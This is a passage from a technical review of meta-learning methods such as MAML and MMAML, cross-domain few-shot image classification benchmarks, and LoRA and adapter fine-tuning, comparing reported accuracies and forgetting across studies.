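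The regression test used five families of functions: sine waves, straight lines, quadratics, absolute-value functions and hyperbolic tangents (S-shaped curves). Each task supplied five noisy points, and the network had to predict the function between −5 and 5. The comparison included a separate MAML model for each family, with the true family given at test time. Another variant used the same kind of encoder and modulation but had no gradient steps in training or testing. The table gives mean squared errors.

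| Method | Two families | Three families | Five families |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 1.085 | 1.231 | 1.668 |
| Separate MAML models, true family given | 0.433 | 0.713 | 1.082 |
| Modulation trained without gradient steps | 0.362 | 0.548 | 0.898 |
| MMAML, after modulation only | 2.421 | 1.923 | 2.166 |
| MMAML, after gradient steps | 0.336 | 0.444 | 0.868 |

With five families, the unmodulated MMAML network had an error of 17.299. Modulation reduced it to 2.166, and five gradient steps then reduced it to 0.868. Before these steps, the modulated network was still worse than fully adapted MAML, but like MAML's initialisation, it had been trained only for its performance after them. When the network was instead trained to perform well after modulation alone, its error was 0.898. Compared with this version, adding the gradient steps reduced the error by only 3% with five families, though by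 19% with three. Most of MMAML's advantage over MAML on this test therefore comes from the encoder.

MMAML also beats separate MAML models chosen using each task's true function family. A separate model for sine waves has one starting point for every amplitude, frequency and phase, while MMAML's encoder can narrow these down too. MMAML also has an extra network, and the comparison included no MAML model of the same total size, so the added size may explain some of the gain.

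For images, Vuorio and colleagues mixed handwritten characters with MiniImageNet photographs, and then added three more datasets: another set of photographs, birds and aircraft.

| Task | MAML | Separate MAML models | MMAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two datasets, 5 classes, 1 image each | 66.80% | 66.85% | 69.93% |
| Two datasets, 5 classes, 5 images each | 77.79% | 73.07% | 78.73% |
| Two datasets, 20 classes, 1 image each | 44.69% or 35.52% | 53.15% | 47.80% |
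| Five datasets, 5 classes, 1 image each | 44.09% | 45.46% | 49.06% |
| Five datasets, 5 classes, 5 images each | 54.41% | 55.92% | 60.83% |
| Five datasets, 20 classes, 1 image each | 28.85% | 33.78% | 33.97% |

The paper gives two different figures for MAML with 20 classes and two datasets. The lower one matches the average of its results for the separate datasets. MMAML beats shared MAML in every row, by 1 to 6 points using the higher figure.

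MMAML's lead over the separate models is less convincing. The separate MiniImageNet model scored 35.9% with one image per class, whereas Finn and colleagues had reported 48.7% for MAML on that benchmark. Matching the published figure would have raised the average in the first row to about 73%, above MMAML. Vuorio and colleagues think the separate models overfitted their smaller datasets. They also used a wider network than the original MAML one, and Zintgraf and colleagues found that greater width hurt MAML.

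With 20 classes and two datasets, separate models scored 53.15% and MMAML 47.80%. This may be because modulation recovers most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by sharing an initialisation. In the three-dataset version of this test, MAML scored 57.9% on handwritten characters, MMAML 85.0% and the separate model 91.6%. The separate models also had a learning rate chosen for each dataset, ten times as large for characters as for photographs, while MMAML used the same rate for all datasets.

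The benefit of modulation varied widely across simulated control tasks. When a point had to find a hidden goal in one of four areas, modulation raised the average return from −523 to −209, while a policy trained on a single area reached −109. For a four-legged robot with the same kind of task, modulation only raised the return from −953 to −904.

### When the support set suggests the wrong task

An encoder can confuse one kind of task with another, which does more harm the more their answers differ. With five families of functions, MMAML's task vectors for straight lines, absolute-value functions and hyperbolic tangents overlapped. The absolute-value functions had slopes of at most 0.15, so they were nearly flat, and confusing them with straight lines does little harm.

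Hyperbolic tangents can be a more serious problem. The function 3·tanh(x) stays between 2.9 and 3 when x is above 2, so five noisy points from that region look like a flat line at 3. At x = −3 the true value is about −3, and a model that fits the flat line would have a squared error of about 36. More gradient steps on the same five points can't correct this, because the line already fits them. If the points are spread at random over the whole range, all five fall above x = 2 only about once in 400 tasks. But a machine that has so far run under one set of conditions may have collected all its data in a similarly narrow region.

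Zintgraf and colleagues measured how unrepresentative data affected CAVIA when it filled in photographs of faces from 100 of their pixels. The mean squared error over the whole image was 0.014 when the pixels were scattered at random and 0.047 when they were taken in order from the top left corner.

Even when the support set contains enough information to reveal the mistake, not all three methods can correct it. CNAPs makes a single pass and doesn't compare the result with the support labels. CAVIA's gradient steps change γ and β directly, so they can correct modulation that fits the support set poorly. MMAML's steps can compensate by changing the other weights, but the fixed γ values limit how well this works. In a plain layer, the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to γ, and so is the effect of those weights on the output. One gradient step therefore changes the modulated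 output in proportion to γ². If the encoder wrongly sets γ to 0.1, the unit adapts a hundred times more slowly than at γ = 1, and at γ = 0 its incoming weights don't change at all.

Perez and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much a wrong γ can reduce accuracy. In their trained question-answering model, they replaced every γ with its average over the training data, which removed the question's influence on it. Accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points, compared with one point when they did the same to β. An average γ may suit no question, so this could overstate the harm from mistaking one real task for another.

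The encoder can also fail on tasks unlike any it saw in meta-training. When Requeima and colleagues meta-trained CNAPs only on the photographs used to train its base model, it scored 51.4% on handwritten characters. Fine-tuning scored 63.0%, and CNAPs meta-trained on all eight collections scored 89.7%.

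## Accuracy on tasks unlike the training tasks

Meta-training resembles ordinary training, with tasks in place of examples. MAML, CNAPs, CAVIA and MMAML all look for shared parameters θ that give a low value of

E_{T∼p(T)} [ Q_T(U(θ, C_T)) ]

where p(T) is the distribution that supplies the training tasks, C_T is the context for task T, and Q_T is the query loss of the adapted model. A developer can only average over the tasks at hand. A low average is good evidence about further tasks from p(T), but weak evidence about tasks from anywhere else. Modulation doesn't remove this limit. Devos and Dandi (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Learning to Meta-Learn*, point out that CNAPs and MMAML still assume a fixed distribution of tasks, even if it contains several groups.

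The earlier two-task example shows how MAML can do worse than joint training on a new task. MAML started at θ = 0.2 and joint training at 0.8. Suppose the model is deployed on a third task, with the same curvature as the slow one, whose optimum is at θ = 3. After one step, MAML's loss is 2.51 and joint training's is 1.55, because joint training happened to start closer. If the optimum were at −3, MAML would do better. The ranking depends on where the new task's optimum lies, and the data used in meta-training contained no information about that.

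Most benchmarks for learning from a few examples take their test classes from the same dataset as the training classes, so they don't measure accuracy on tasks unlike the training tasks. A cross-domain test takes its test classes from a different dataset.

### From everyday photographs to bird species

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, trained 18-layer networks on MiniImageNet and tested them on photographs of birds. Each test task had five species, with five labelled photographs of each. In the simplest method, which they called the baseline, they trained an ordinary classifier on MiniImageNet, froze its features, and trained a new final layer on the 25 bird photographs.

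They compared it with MAML and three meta-learners that classify by similarity. A prototypical network averages the features of each class's support images and assigns a query image to the class with the nearest average. A matching network compares the query image with every support image using a fixed similarity measure, while a relation network learns the measure.

| Method | Accuracy on bird species |
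|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.6% |
| Baseline with a similarity-based final layer | 62.0% |
| Prototypical network | 62.0% |
| Relation network | 57.7% |
| Matching network | 53.1% |
| First-order MAML | 51.3% |

The margins of error are about 0.7 points, so the baseline's lead is not noise. When training and test images were both birds, the baseline came last with 64.2%, behind MAML at 75.8% and the prototypical network at 76.4%. However, those figures come from a four-layer network, and Chen and colleagues found that deeper networks narrow the gaps between methods on birds, so the change of dataset explains only part of the reversal.

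Their explanation is that the meta-learners had trained only on support sets from one dataset, while the baseline trains a new classifier on whatever images it receives. The baseline did better even with frozen features, although BOIL's results suggest that adapting the features helps on unfamiliar datasets.

The baseline trained its new layer for 100 iterations, while MAML took only a few gradient steps. When Chen and colleagues gave MAML 100 steps as well, its accuracy on birds improved considerably, and so did the matching network's when they trained a new final layer for it. They concluded that these two methods had fallen behind because they adapted too little. However, extra adaptation could lower the prototypical network's accuracy when the new classes resembled the training classes.

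Chen and colleagues chose when to stop meta-training by testing on other bird species, which helped the meta-learners by giving them some indirect exposure to birds.

Earlier papers had also underestimated the baseline. On MiniImageNet itself, with five images per class, the baseline scored 54.5% without data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes during training) and 62.5% with it, close to MAML's 62.7%.

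### From photographs to crops, satellites, skin and X-rays

Bird photographs still look much like the training images. In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo and colleagues (2020) tested models trained on MiniImageNet on four less familiar kinds of image: crop diseases, satellite views, skin lesions and chest X-rays. They found that pretraining followed by fine-tuning outperformed meta-learning. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning*, Cai and Shen (2020) quote the scores of the best fine-tuned model trained only on MiniImageNet. With five images per class, it reached 88.7% on crops, 80.5% on satellite images, 47.2% on skin and 26.0% on X-rays. Guessing among the five classes would give 20%.

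*Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation* (Wang and Deng, 2021) compares fine-tuning with three meta-learners on these four datasets and on four closer ones: birds, cars, places and plants. With five images per class, fine-tuning averaged 61.1% over the eight datasets, while the meta-learners averaged between 50.7% and 57.2% without fine-tuning. This gap of 4 to 10 points overstates the benefit of ordinary pretraining, because only the fine-tuned network was trained further on the support images and augmented copies of them.

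Wang and Deng then tried to make the meta-learners more robust. Their method, adversarial task augmentation, aims at a low loss on every task distribution within some distance of the training distribution. In practice it makes training tasks harder in three steps:

1. Take an ordinary training task. In up to half of the cases, pass all its images through a random filter that changes textures but keeps shapes.
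2. Compute how the query loss responds to each pixel, and change the support and query images in the direction that raises the loss. Repeat this 5 or 10 times, leaving the labels alone.
3. Update the model on the altered task.

*Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (Hu and Ma, 2022) instead alters the network's internal features, scaling them by γ and shifting them by β as FiLM does. The method uses γ and β only during training, to make the task harder. A small classifier learns to tell altered features from original ones. Training adjusts γ and β to make the two easier to tell apart, and adjusts the rest of the network to make this harder, so that the features depend less on superficial differences between datasets. The way γ and β are chosen matters, since an earlier method that drew them at random lowered one meta-learner's accuracy on crops from 81.9%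 to 70.1% in Wang and Deng's tests.

The table gives results for one of the meta-learners, a graph network that links query images to support images and passes label information along the links. Each task has five classes with five images each.

| Test images | Fine-tuning | Graph network, not fine-tuned | Task augmentation, then fine-tuned | Feature augmentation, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
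| Birds | 63.8% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 51.2% | 43.7% | 54.3% | 55.8% |
| Places | 70.7% | 70.9% | 76.6% | 76.9% |
| Plants | 56.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| Crops | 89.8% | 83.1% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Satellite | 81.6% | 78.7% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Skin | 49.5% | 42.5% | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| X-rays | 25.4% | 23.9% | 25.1% | 25.0% |

Both papers conclude that meta-learners with their augmentation beat fine-tuning under distribution shift. The graph network clearly beats fine-tuning on the first six datasets, by 1.6 to 8.1 points. On the skin dataset the difference is less than a point, and on X-rays the graph network is slightly behind.

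This comparison was fairer than the earlier ones. Fine-tuning and the meta-learners trained on the same five real images and 15 augmented copies per class, for the same number of passes. Both started from features pretrained on the same 64 classes, but the meta-learners then trained further on those classes. The optimisers also differed. Fine-tuning used the settings of Guo and colleagues, which may not have been the best for the new set-up.

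More importantly, neither comparison includes a meta-learner that was fine-tuned but not adversarially trained, so the lead over ordinary fine-tuning could come from the graph network itself. Cai and Shen's results suggest that much of it does. With 20 satellite images per class, a graph network they fine-tuned without adversarial training reached 94.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for a fine-tuned ordinary classifier. Both used augmented copies of the images.

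The two papers also don't provide independent evidence about the baseline. Hu and Ma's fine-tuning scores match Wang and Deng's to the second decimal in all 16 tests, even though the papers describe different numbers of passes for tasks with one image per class. The most likely explanation is that Hu and Ma reused the earlier figures.

### Near and distant datasets

Cai and Shen asked whether meta-training could prepare a network specifically for fine-tuning. In each round of their method, meta fine-tuning, the inner loop trains the last block of a ten-layer network on the support images. A graph network then classifies the query images from the updated features, and the outer loop uses the query loss to improve the initial weights, ignoring second derivatives as in first-order MAML. They compared meta fine-tuning with simple fine-tuning of an ordinary pretrained network.

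| Test images | Meta fine-tuning, 5 images per class | Simple fine-tuning, 5 images | Meta fine-tuning, 20 images | Simple fine-tuning, 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 96.1% | 92.2% | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Satellite | 87.1% | 82.7% | 95.0% | 87.8% |
| Skin | 53.0% | 61.8% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| X-rays | 26.8% | 31.6% | 32.8% | 35.9% |

Cai and Shen conclude that meta fine-tuning works better on datasets similar to the training images, while simple fine-tuning works better on very different ones. They suggest that meta fine-tuning on MiniImageNet made the network less suited to later fine-tuning on very different images.

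The skin results weaken this conclusion. Meta fine-tuning beat simple fine-tuning with 20 images per class, and simple fine-tuning scored higher with 5 images than with 20, which is implausible. The 61.8% reported for simple fine-tuning is also 12 points above what Wang and Deng measured for fine-tuning on the same kind of task. The two methods also differ in architecture, since only meta fine-tuning used a graph network.

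A cleaner experiment used the graph network throughout, with 20 images per class:

| Graph network | Satellite | Skin |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 86.6% | 52.3% |
| Simple fine-tuning | 90.3% | 61.0% |
| Simple fine-tuning with augmented copies | 94.6% | 63.3% |
| Meta fine-tuning with augmented copies | 95.0% | 62.7% |

The last two rows differ by less than a point on each dataset, and their margins of error overlap. Fine-tuning and augmented copies each helped substantially, but meta-training for fine-tuning made almost no difference. The near-and-far pattern may be real, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

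### Training for the worst tasks

MAML minimises an average, so it can leave a high loss on rare or difficult tasks. An alternative is to minimise the loss on the worst task:

min_θ max_T Q_T(U(θ, C_T))

In the two-task example, MAML's starting point of 0.2 leaves a loss of 0.013 on the slow task and 0.051 on the fast one. The solution that minimizes the larger loss starts at 1/3, where both losses are 0.036. Compared with MAML, it reduces the larger loss by 30% but raises the sum of the two losses from 0.064 to 0.071.

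Training only on the single worst task can sacrifice too much elsewhere. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, instead trained a generator to make difficult tasks more common. The method needs tasks that a few numbers can describe, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine wave. Each round works as follows:

1. The generator, an invertible neural network, takes descriptions of ordinary tasks and changes their numbers to produce new tasks.
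2. The learner adapts to each new task through MAML's inner loop, and the outer loop lowers the average query loss.
3. The generator's parameters change so that tasks with above-average loss become more likely.

Game theory calls this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here the learner) moves first and a follower (the generator) responds. The objective is

min_θ max_φ E_{T∼p_φ}[ Q_T(U(θ, C_T)) ] − λ KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ)

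where p₀ is the original task distribution, p_φ is the generated one, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far apart they are. The number λ sets the penalty for moving away from p₀. With λ = 0, the generator collapsed onto a narrow band of amplitudes and phases, and the learner then did very badly on ordinary waves.

The table gives mean squared errors on sine waves, with five points per wave. "Hardest half" means the 50% of test waves with the largest errors.

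| Training | Ordinary waves, all | Ordinary waves, hardest half | Generated waves, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML (average task) | 0.499 | 0.858 | 0.508 |
| Worst task only | 0.539 | 0.868 | 0.548 |
| Hardest fraction of tasks | 0.479 | 0.793 | 0.499 |
| Task generator | 0.459 | 0.782 | 0.405 |

The last column favours the new method, because the generated test waves come from the distribution it trained on. It did better on them than on ordinary waves, so they were no longer difficult for it. On ordinary waves, which are a fairer test, training with the generator reduced MAML's error by 8% on average and by 9% on the hardest half. Training on the hardest fraction of tasks, which needs no generator, achieved half the average gain and most of the gain on the hardest half. It was also slightly more accurate than the generator method in one of the two tests on a simulated pendulum.

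The generator shifts probability among tasks within a known range, so it can prepare a model for a deployment where difficult tasks are more frequent, but not for a kind of task outside that range. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that numerical descriptions may be unavailable in image classification. Wang and Deng's method avoids that problem by changing pixels directly. However, small changes to photographs may never produce anything like an X-ray, which would explain the lack of improvement on X-rays.

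### More varied training tasks

Training meta-learners on many datasets should help if they fail on new ones because they were trained on only one. *Meta-Album* (Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues, 2023) collects 40 image datasets from ten domains, including plants, vehicles, microscopy and printed characters, and uses 30 of them to compare methods on datasets absent from meta-training. The shift is milder than from photographs to X-rays because training and test datasets can share a domain, as when a model trains on fungi and is tested on flowers.

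The prototypical network was the most accurate method with 5, 10 or 20 images per class, but fine-tuning the last layer of a pretrained network was slightly more accurate with one. Fine-tuning also beat MAML and the matching network. In the bird experiment, by contrast, the baseline beat the prototypical network by 3.5 points.

The wider range of training datasets could explain the difference, but so could the amount of training. Ullah and colleagues meta-trained on 60,000 tasks and pretrained the fine-tuning network on 60,000 batches of 16 images. A five-class task with 5 support and 16 query images per class contains 105 images, so the meta-learners processed about six times as many images as the fine-tuning network. In the bird experiment, based on the settings Chen and colleagues describe, the baseline processed at least 15 million images, counting repeats, and the meta-learners processed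 about 4 million. In each study, the most accurate method came from the group that had processed more images.

Ullah and colleagues also tested tasks with 2 to 20 classes and 1 to 20 images per class. The meta-learners were more accurate on these than on tasks with five classes and one image per class, while fine-tuning was less accurate. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of classes (−0.55) than with the number of images per class (0.1).

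Devos and Dandi instead adapt the initialisation itself to the new distribution, by adding a third loop to MAML. When given a new family of tasks, the model takes a meta-training step on a few tasks from that family, and then adapts to the task of interest. In a small test, each family consisted of sine waves with the same phase but different amplitudes. After meta-training on five related waves, the new method fitted the next wave better than MAML did. However, the method needs more labelled data. The five related waves supplied 50 labelled points, compared with five for the wave of interest.

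These image experiments used small networks, mostly of 10 or 18 layers, trained on modest datasets, so their rankings may not hold for today's large pretrained models. Devos and Dandi cite later work in which ordinary pretraining overtook meta-learning from scratch as networks became deeper, and pretraining followed by meta-learning did better still. Ullah and colleagues report that the winner of a 2021 contest on part of Meta-Album combined several pretrained networks and scored between 92% and 99% on the five final datasets. They suggest that networks pretrained on massive unlabelled datasets might make meta-learning unnecessary for image classification. However, the contest took its training and test classes from the same datasets, so its scores don't measure accuracy on tasks very different from the training tasks.

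## Training small modules on a frozen model

Ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning performed well on unfamiliar images, and developers adapt large language models the same way. But full fine-tuning requires a separate copy of the weights for each task, and for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, each copy takes up 350 GB. With adapters, developers freeze the base model and use gradient descent to train only a small set of added parameters, often less than 1% of the total, so they don't need a full copy for each task.

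### Where the added parameters go

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token's vector separately. The attention part multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each query with the keys of other tokens, adds up those tokens' values in proportion to the match, and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix.

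Bottleneck adapters are small networks inserted into this sequence. The original design has two per layer, one after each part. Each adapter shrinks a token's vector h to a few numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function σ, expands the result and adds it back:

h ← h + W_up σ(W_down h)

An adapter with a bottleneck of 64 has about 524,000 parameters if each token's vector contains 4,096 numbers. The adapter can compute new features of a token's vector, but only the frozen attention matrices can pass them on to other tokens.

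Learned prompts are extra vectors placed ahead of the input. Gradient descent finds them, so they needn't correspond to any words. Prefix tuning goes further and adds trained keys and values to the attention part of every layer. The attention result for a token then becomes

(1 − λ) · (original result) + λ · (mixture of the trained values)

where λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. The prefix can add information and dilute what was there, but within that layer it can't change how the token weighs the other input tokens against each other. It also uses up some of the length available for the input. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found prefix tuning difficult to optimise, and adding trained parameters didn't reliably improve it.

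LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, works alongside an existing weight matrix. It replaces W with

W + (α/r)BA

where W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64, and α is a constant. Dividing by r keeps the size of the update roughly steady when r changes.

Each row of A responds to one pattern in the input, and the matching column of B determines what to add to the output when that pattern appears. A rank-8 adapter can therefore detect eight new patterns per matrix, while FiLM can't detect any. But LoRA can't do everything FiLM can, because rescaling thousands of units by different amounts changes the matrix in thousands of independent directions, and a rank-8 update can change it in only eight.

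LoRA's effect depends on which weight matrix it modifies. Changes to the query matrix affect which tokens each token attends to, changes to the value matrix affect what information passes between tokens, and changes to the feed-forward matrices affect how the layer processes each token.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. The two can't both start at zero. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradients for the adapter are

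∇B = (α/r) G Aᵀ and ∇A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. When only B starts at zero, B is updated first, and A begins to change once B is nonzero.

### Counting the parameters

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many.

Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers. The query matrix in each layer is 4,096 by 4,096, so its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters. The value matrix is only 4,096 by 1,024 because several sets of queries share one set of values. Its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 40,960 parameters. Adapting both matrices in every layer takes 32 × (65,536 + 40,960) = 3,407,872 parameters, or about 0.05% of the model.

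Training fewer parameters mainly saves memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two extra numbers for every parameter it trains, so with LoRA it stores them only for the adapter. Hu and colleagues report that LoRA reduced training memory for GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

LoRA's effect on computation is less clear. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. This matches a simple count, since a training step consists of three computations of similar size (the forward pass, the gradients for the activations and the gradients for the weights), and LoRA skips nearly all of the third. However, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA adds computation in training, most noticeably on a single GPU. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured 43.1 tokens per second per GPU with LoRA and 32.5 with full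 fine-tuning.

### Many adapters on one server

Adapting GPT-3 to 100 tasks by full fine-tuning would require 35 TB of storage. Using rank-4 adapters of 35 MB each on the query and value matrices would require about 354 GB, nearly all of it for the shared base model.

The server loads the base model into GPU memory once. When requests for different tasks arrive together, it multiplies all their inputs by the frozen weights in one operation, then adds the output of the right adapter to each result. It keeps adapters that don't fit in GPU memory in main memory and loads them when a request needs them. With many adapters in use, this constant loading slows the server down.

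*Compress then Serve* (Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of data loaded by compressing adapters together. It approximates each product BᵢAᵢ as UΣᵢVᵀ, where a group of similar adapters shares U and V. These two matrices stay on the GPU, so the server loads only Σᵢ for each adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix at rank 16, Σᵢ has 256 numbers, while Bᵢ and Aᵢ together have 131,072. With more than 1,000 adapters on Mistral-7B, the server reached 80% of its single-adapter throughput, which was 1.6 times the throughput of an existing system.

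The compressed adapters kept at least 99% of the originals' scores on ten test tasks, even when they reproduced the original weight changes poorly. The speed test was less realistic because it used randomly generated adapters and produced only ten tokens per request. With such short answers, loading took up a larger share of the total time than it would with long ones.

Alternatively, the adapter can be merged into the base weights by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result. This removes the separate adapter step, so the merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model. Merging is worthwhile when every request uses the same adapter, especially when requests arrive one at a time, because small extra steps then make up more of the delay. It doesn't suit a server that handles requests for different tasks together, since merged weights perform only one task. The server can switch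 tasks by subtracting one update and adding another, but it can't do this for each request within a batch.

Bottleneck adapters can't be merged into the model's weights because they apply a nonlinear function between their two matrices. Hu and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on GPT-2 medium, an older and much smaller language model. Two designs of bottleneck adapter slowed it by 5% and 8% when it processed 16 inputs of 256 tokens together, but by 21% and 30% when it processed a single input of 128 tokens.

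### Learning and forgetting compared with full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning or better. On eight language tasks, a model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, which trained 125 million. LoRA's higher average comes entirely from one task, where it scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning scored 78.7. On the other seven tasks, LoRA averaged 87.3 and full fine-tuning averaged 87.4. The full fine-tuning scores came from earlier papers, where the settings may have been tuned differently.

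The strongest result showing that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning comes from *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (Pandey, 2026). Pandey trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four classification tasks in turn: whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether a film review is positive. Forgetting was measured as the drop in a task's accuracy between the end of training on it and the end of the sequence, averaged over the first three tasks. Over five runs, it was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. However, full fine-tuning still ended with a higher average accuracy, 64.5% against LoRA's 59.5%.

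Those figures also show how much each method had learned before it forgot anything. The fourth task comes last and can't be forgotten, so adding three quarters of the average forgetting back to the final average accuracy gives the average accuracy just after training on each task, which is 79.4% for full fine-tuning and 60.0% for LoRA. Always giving the most common answer would score about 60% on these four validation sets, so LoRA may have forgotten little because it hadn't learned much.

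Pandey also varied how much of BERT stayed frozen. Training only the last layer and the classifier led to 13.2 points of forgetting, and training only the classifier led to 3.1, close to LoRA's 2.6 in that experiment. Pandey concludes that LoRA forgets less mainly because it freezes the base model, and less because of its low rank. The same result would also occur if methods that train fewer parameters simply learn less.

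Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, avoided this problem by tuning the learning rate for each method and checking that all of them learned. They compared LoRA with five other adapter methods on mathematics, programming and image generation, with three runs per setting. LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. For the language models, they measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. After Llama-3.1-8B was adapted to programming, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose by 1.1% with LoRA and 4.4% with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the strongest directions in the original weights. In one programming test, the model solved 31.7% of the problems before adaptation, 37.0% after adaptation with LoRA and 40.5% after adaptation with PiSSA.

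These results compare adapters with each other. The language experiments don't include full fine-tuning, so they can't show that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning does.

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, found the reverse of the usual pattern. They wanted to teach a 14-billion-parameter language model the contents of 178 official clinical guidelines. Other language models rewrote the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers. The researchers trained on either 4,450 of these documents from one model or 17,800 from four, then tested the result on questions about the guidelines and on five other benchmarks covering medicine, university admission exams and following instructions.

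| Training documents | Method | Open questions on guidelines | True-or-false statements on guidelines | Five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 27.9% | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| 4,450 | Full fine-tuning | 66.3% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| 4,450 | LoRA | 65.2% | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| 17,800 | Full fine-tuning | 86.3% | 71.1% | 64.1% |
| 17,800 | LoRA | 77.1% | 70.3% | 61.1% |

LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. The test had 445 open questions, so the 1.1-point gap in the smaller experiment could be due to chance, but the 9.2-point gap in the larger one is too large for that. LoRA forgot more in both experiments, scoring below full fine-tuning on all five other benchmarks. Its largest loss was in following instructions, where accuracy fell from 79.7% to 65.6% after training on all the documents.

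### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The studies disagree partly because they define the word differently. Pandey measured the loss of tasks learned earlier in the same sequence, while the Brazilian study measured the loss of abilities that the base model already had. Li and colleagues measured prediction of ordinary text, which a model can do well even if it no longer follows instructions.

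The learning rate most likely explains much of the rest. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and people often forget to raise it when they switch. Pandey used 0.00002 for both methods, a normal value for full fine-tuning, which would explain why LoRA barely learned.

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method. At standard learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. They then tried six learning rates for each method on separate validation data. LoRA's validation accuracy was above 86% at the three lowest rates, 83.6% at the standard rate and 68.0% at five times the standard. Full fine-tuning varied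 much less, from 86.8% to 83.2%. At each method's best rate, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test data and full fine-tuning 84.1%, equivalent under the two-point margin they had set in advance.

Both methods did best at a quarter of their standard learning rates, so the ratio of ten between them held, but the standard rates were too high. Alderete and colleagues divided α by √r instead of r, which made LoRA's scaling factor four times as large as usual. A larger factor acts much like a higher learning rate, which may explain why the standard rate was too high for LoRA.

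A lower learning rate usually reduces both learning and forgetting, so testing a method at one rate shows only one of its possible trade-offs. A widely cited comparison by Biderman and colleagues (2024) concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this pattern on GPT-2 when each method uses only the rate at which it learns best. The paper also reports that, when the rate varies, some version of full fine-tuning always beats LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Both methods used the same optimiser as pretraining, and the result may not hold for larger models or other optimisers.

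A learning rate that was too high could also account for the Brazilian result, since it can both reduce learning and increase forgetting. Li and colleagues saw something similar in one of their settings, where LoRA was most accurate at a high learning rate but forgot more at that rate than any of the other five methods. Abonizio and colleagues don't report the learning rate or rank they used for LoRA in this comparison, so this explanation can't be checked.

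Abonizio and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025). That study found that LoRA can add strong new directions to a weight matrix that are nearly unrelated to the existing ones, and that these directions cause forgetting. Full fine-tuning doesn't produce them. This could explain the Brazilian result, but Abonizio and colleagues didn't look for such directions in their own models. The two explanations are also compatible, because the directions depend on the training settings, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) notes.

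Rank limits how much an adapter can store. According to Alderete and colleagues, Biderman and colleagues found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Adapters of rank 256 closed the gap when trained on instructions with answers, but not when trained on a large body of ordinary text. Thinking Machines Lab reports that adapting only the attention matrices works less well than adapting all the weight matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. Pandey adapted only the query and value matrices, which are part of attention.

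A fixed rank should limit LoRA more as the data grow. This fits the Brazilian study, where LoRA's shortfall on open questions rose from 1.1 to 9.2 points with four times as many documents. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained adapters to write up clinical notes. At 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above kept up. Those examples contain about 180 million tokens, compared with 70 million in the Brazilian documents. The content may explain the difference, since writing notes in a set format mostly requires one skill applied many times, whereas clinical guidelines contain thousands of separate doses and criteria that the adapter has to store.

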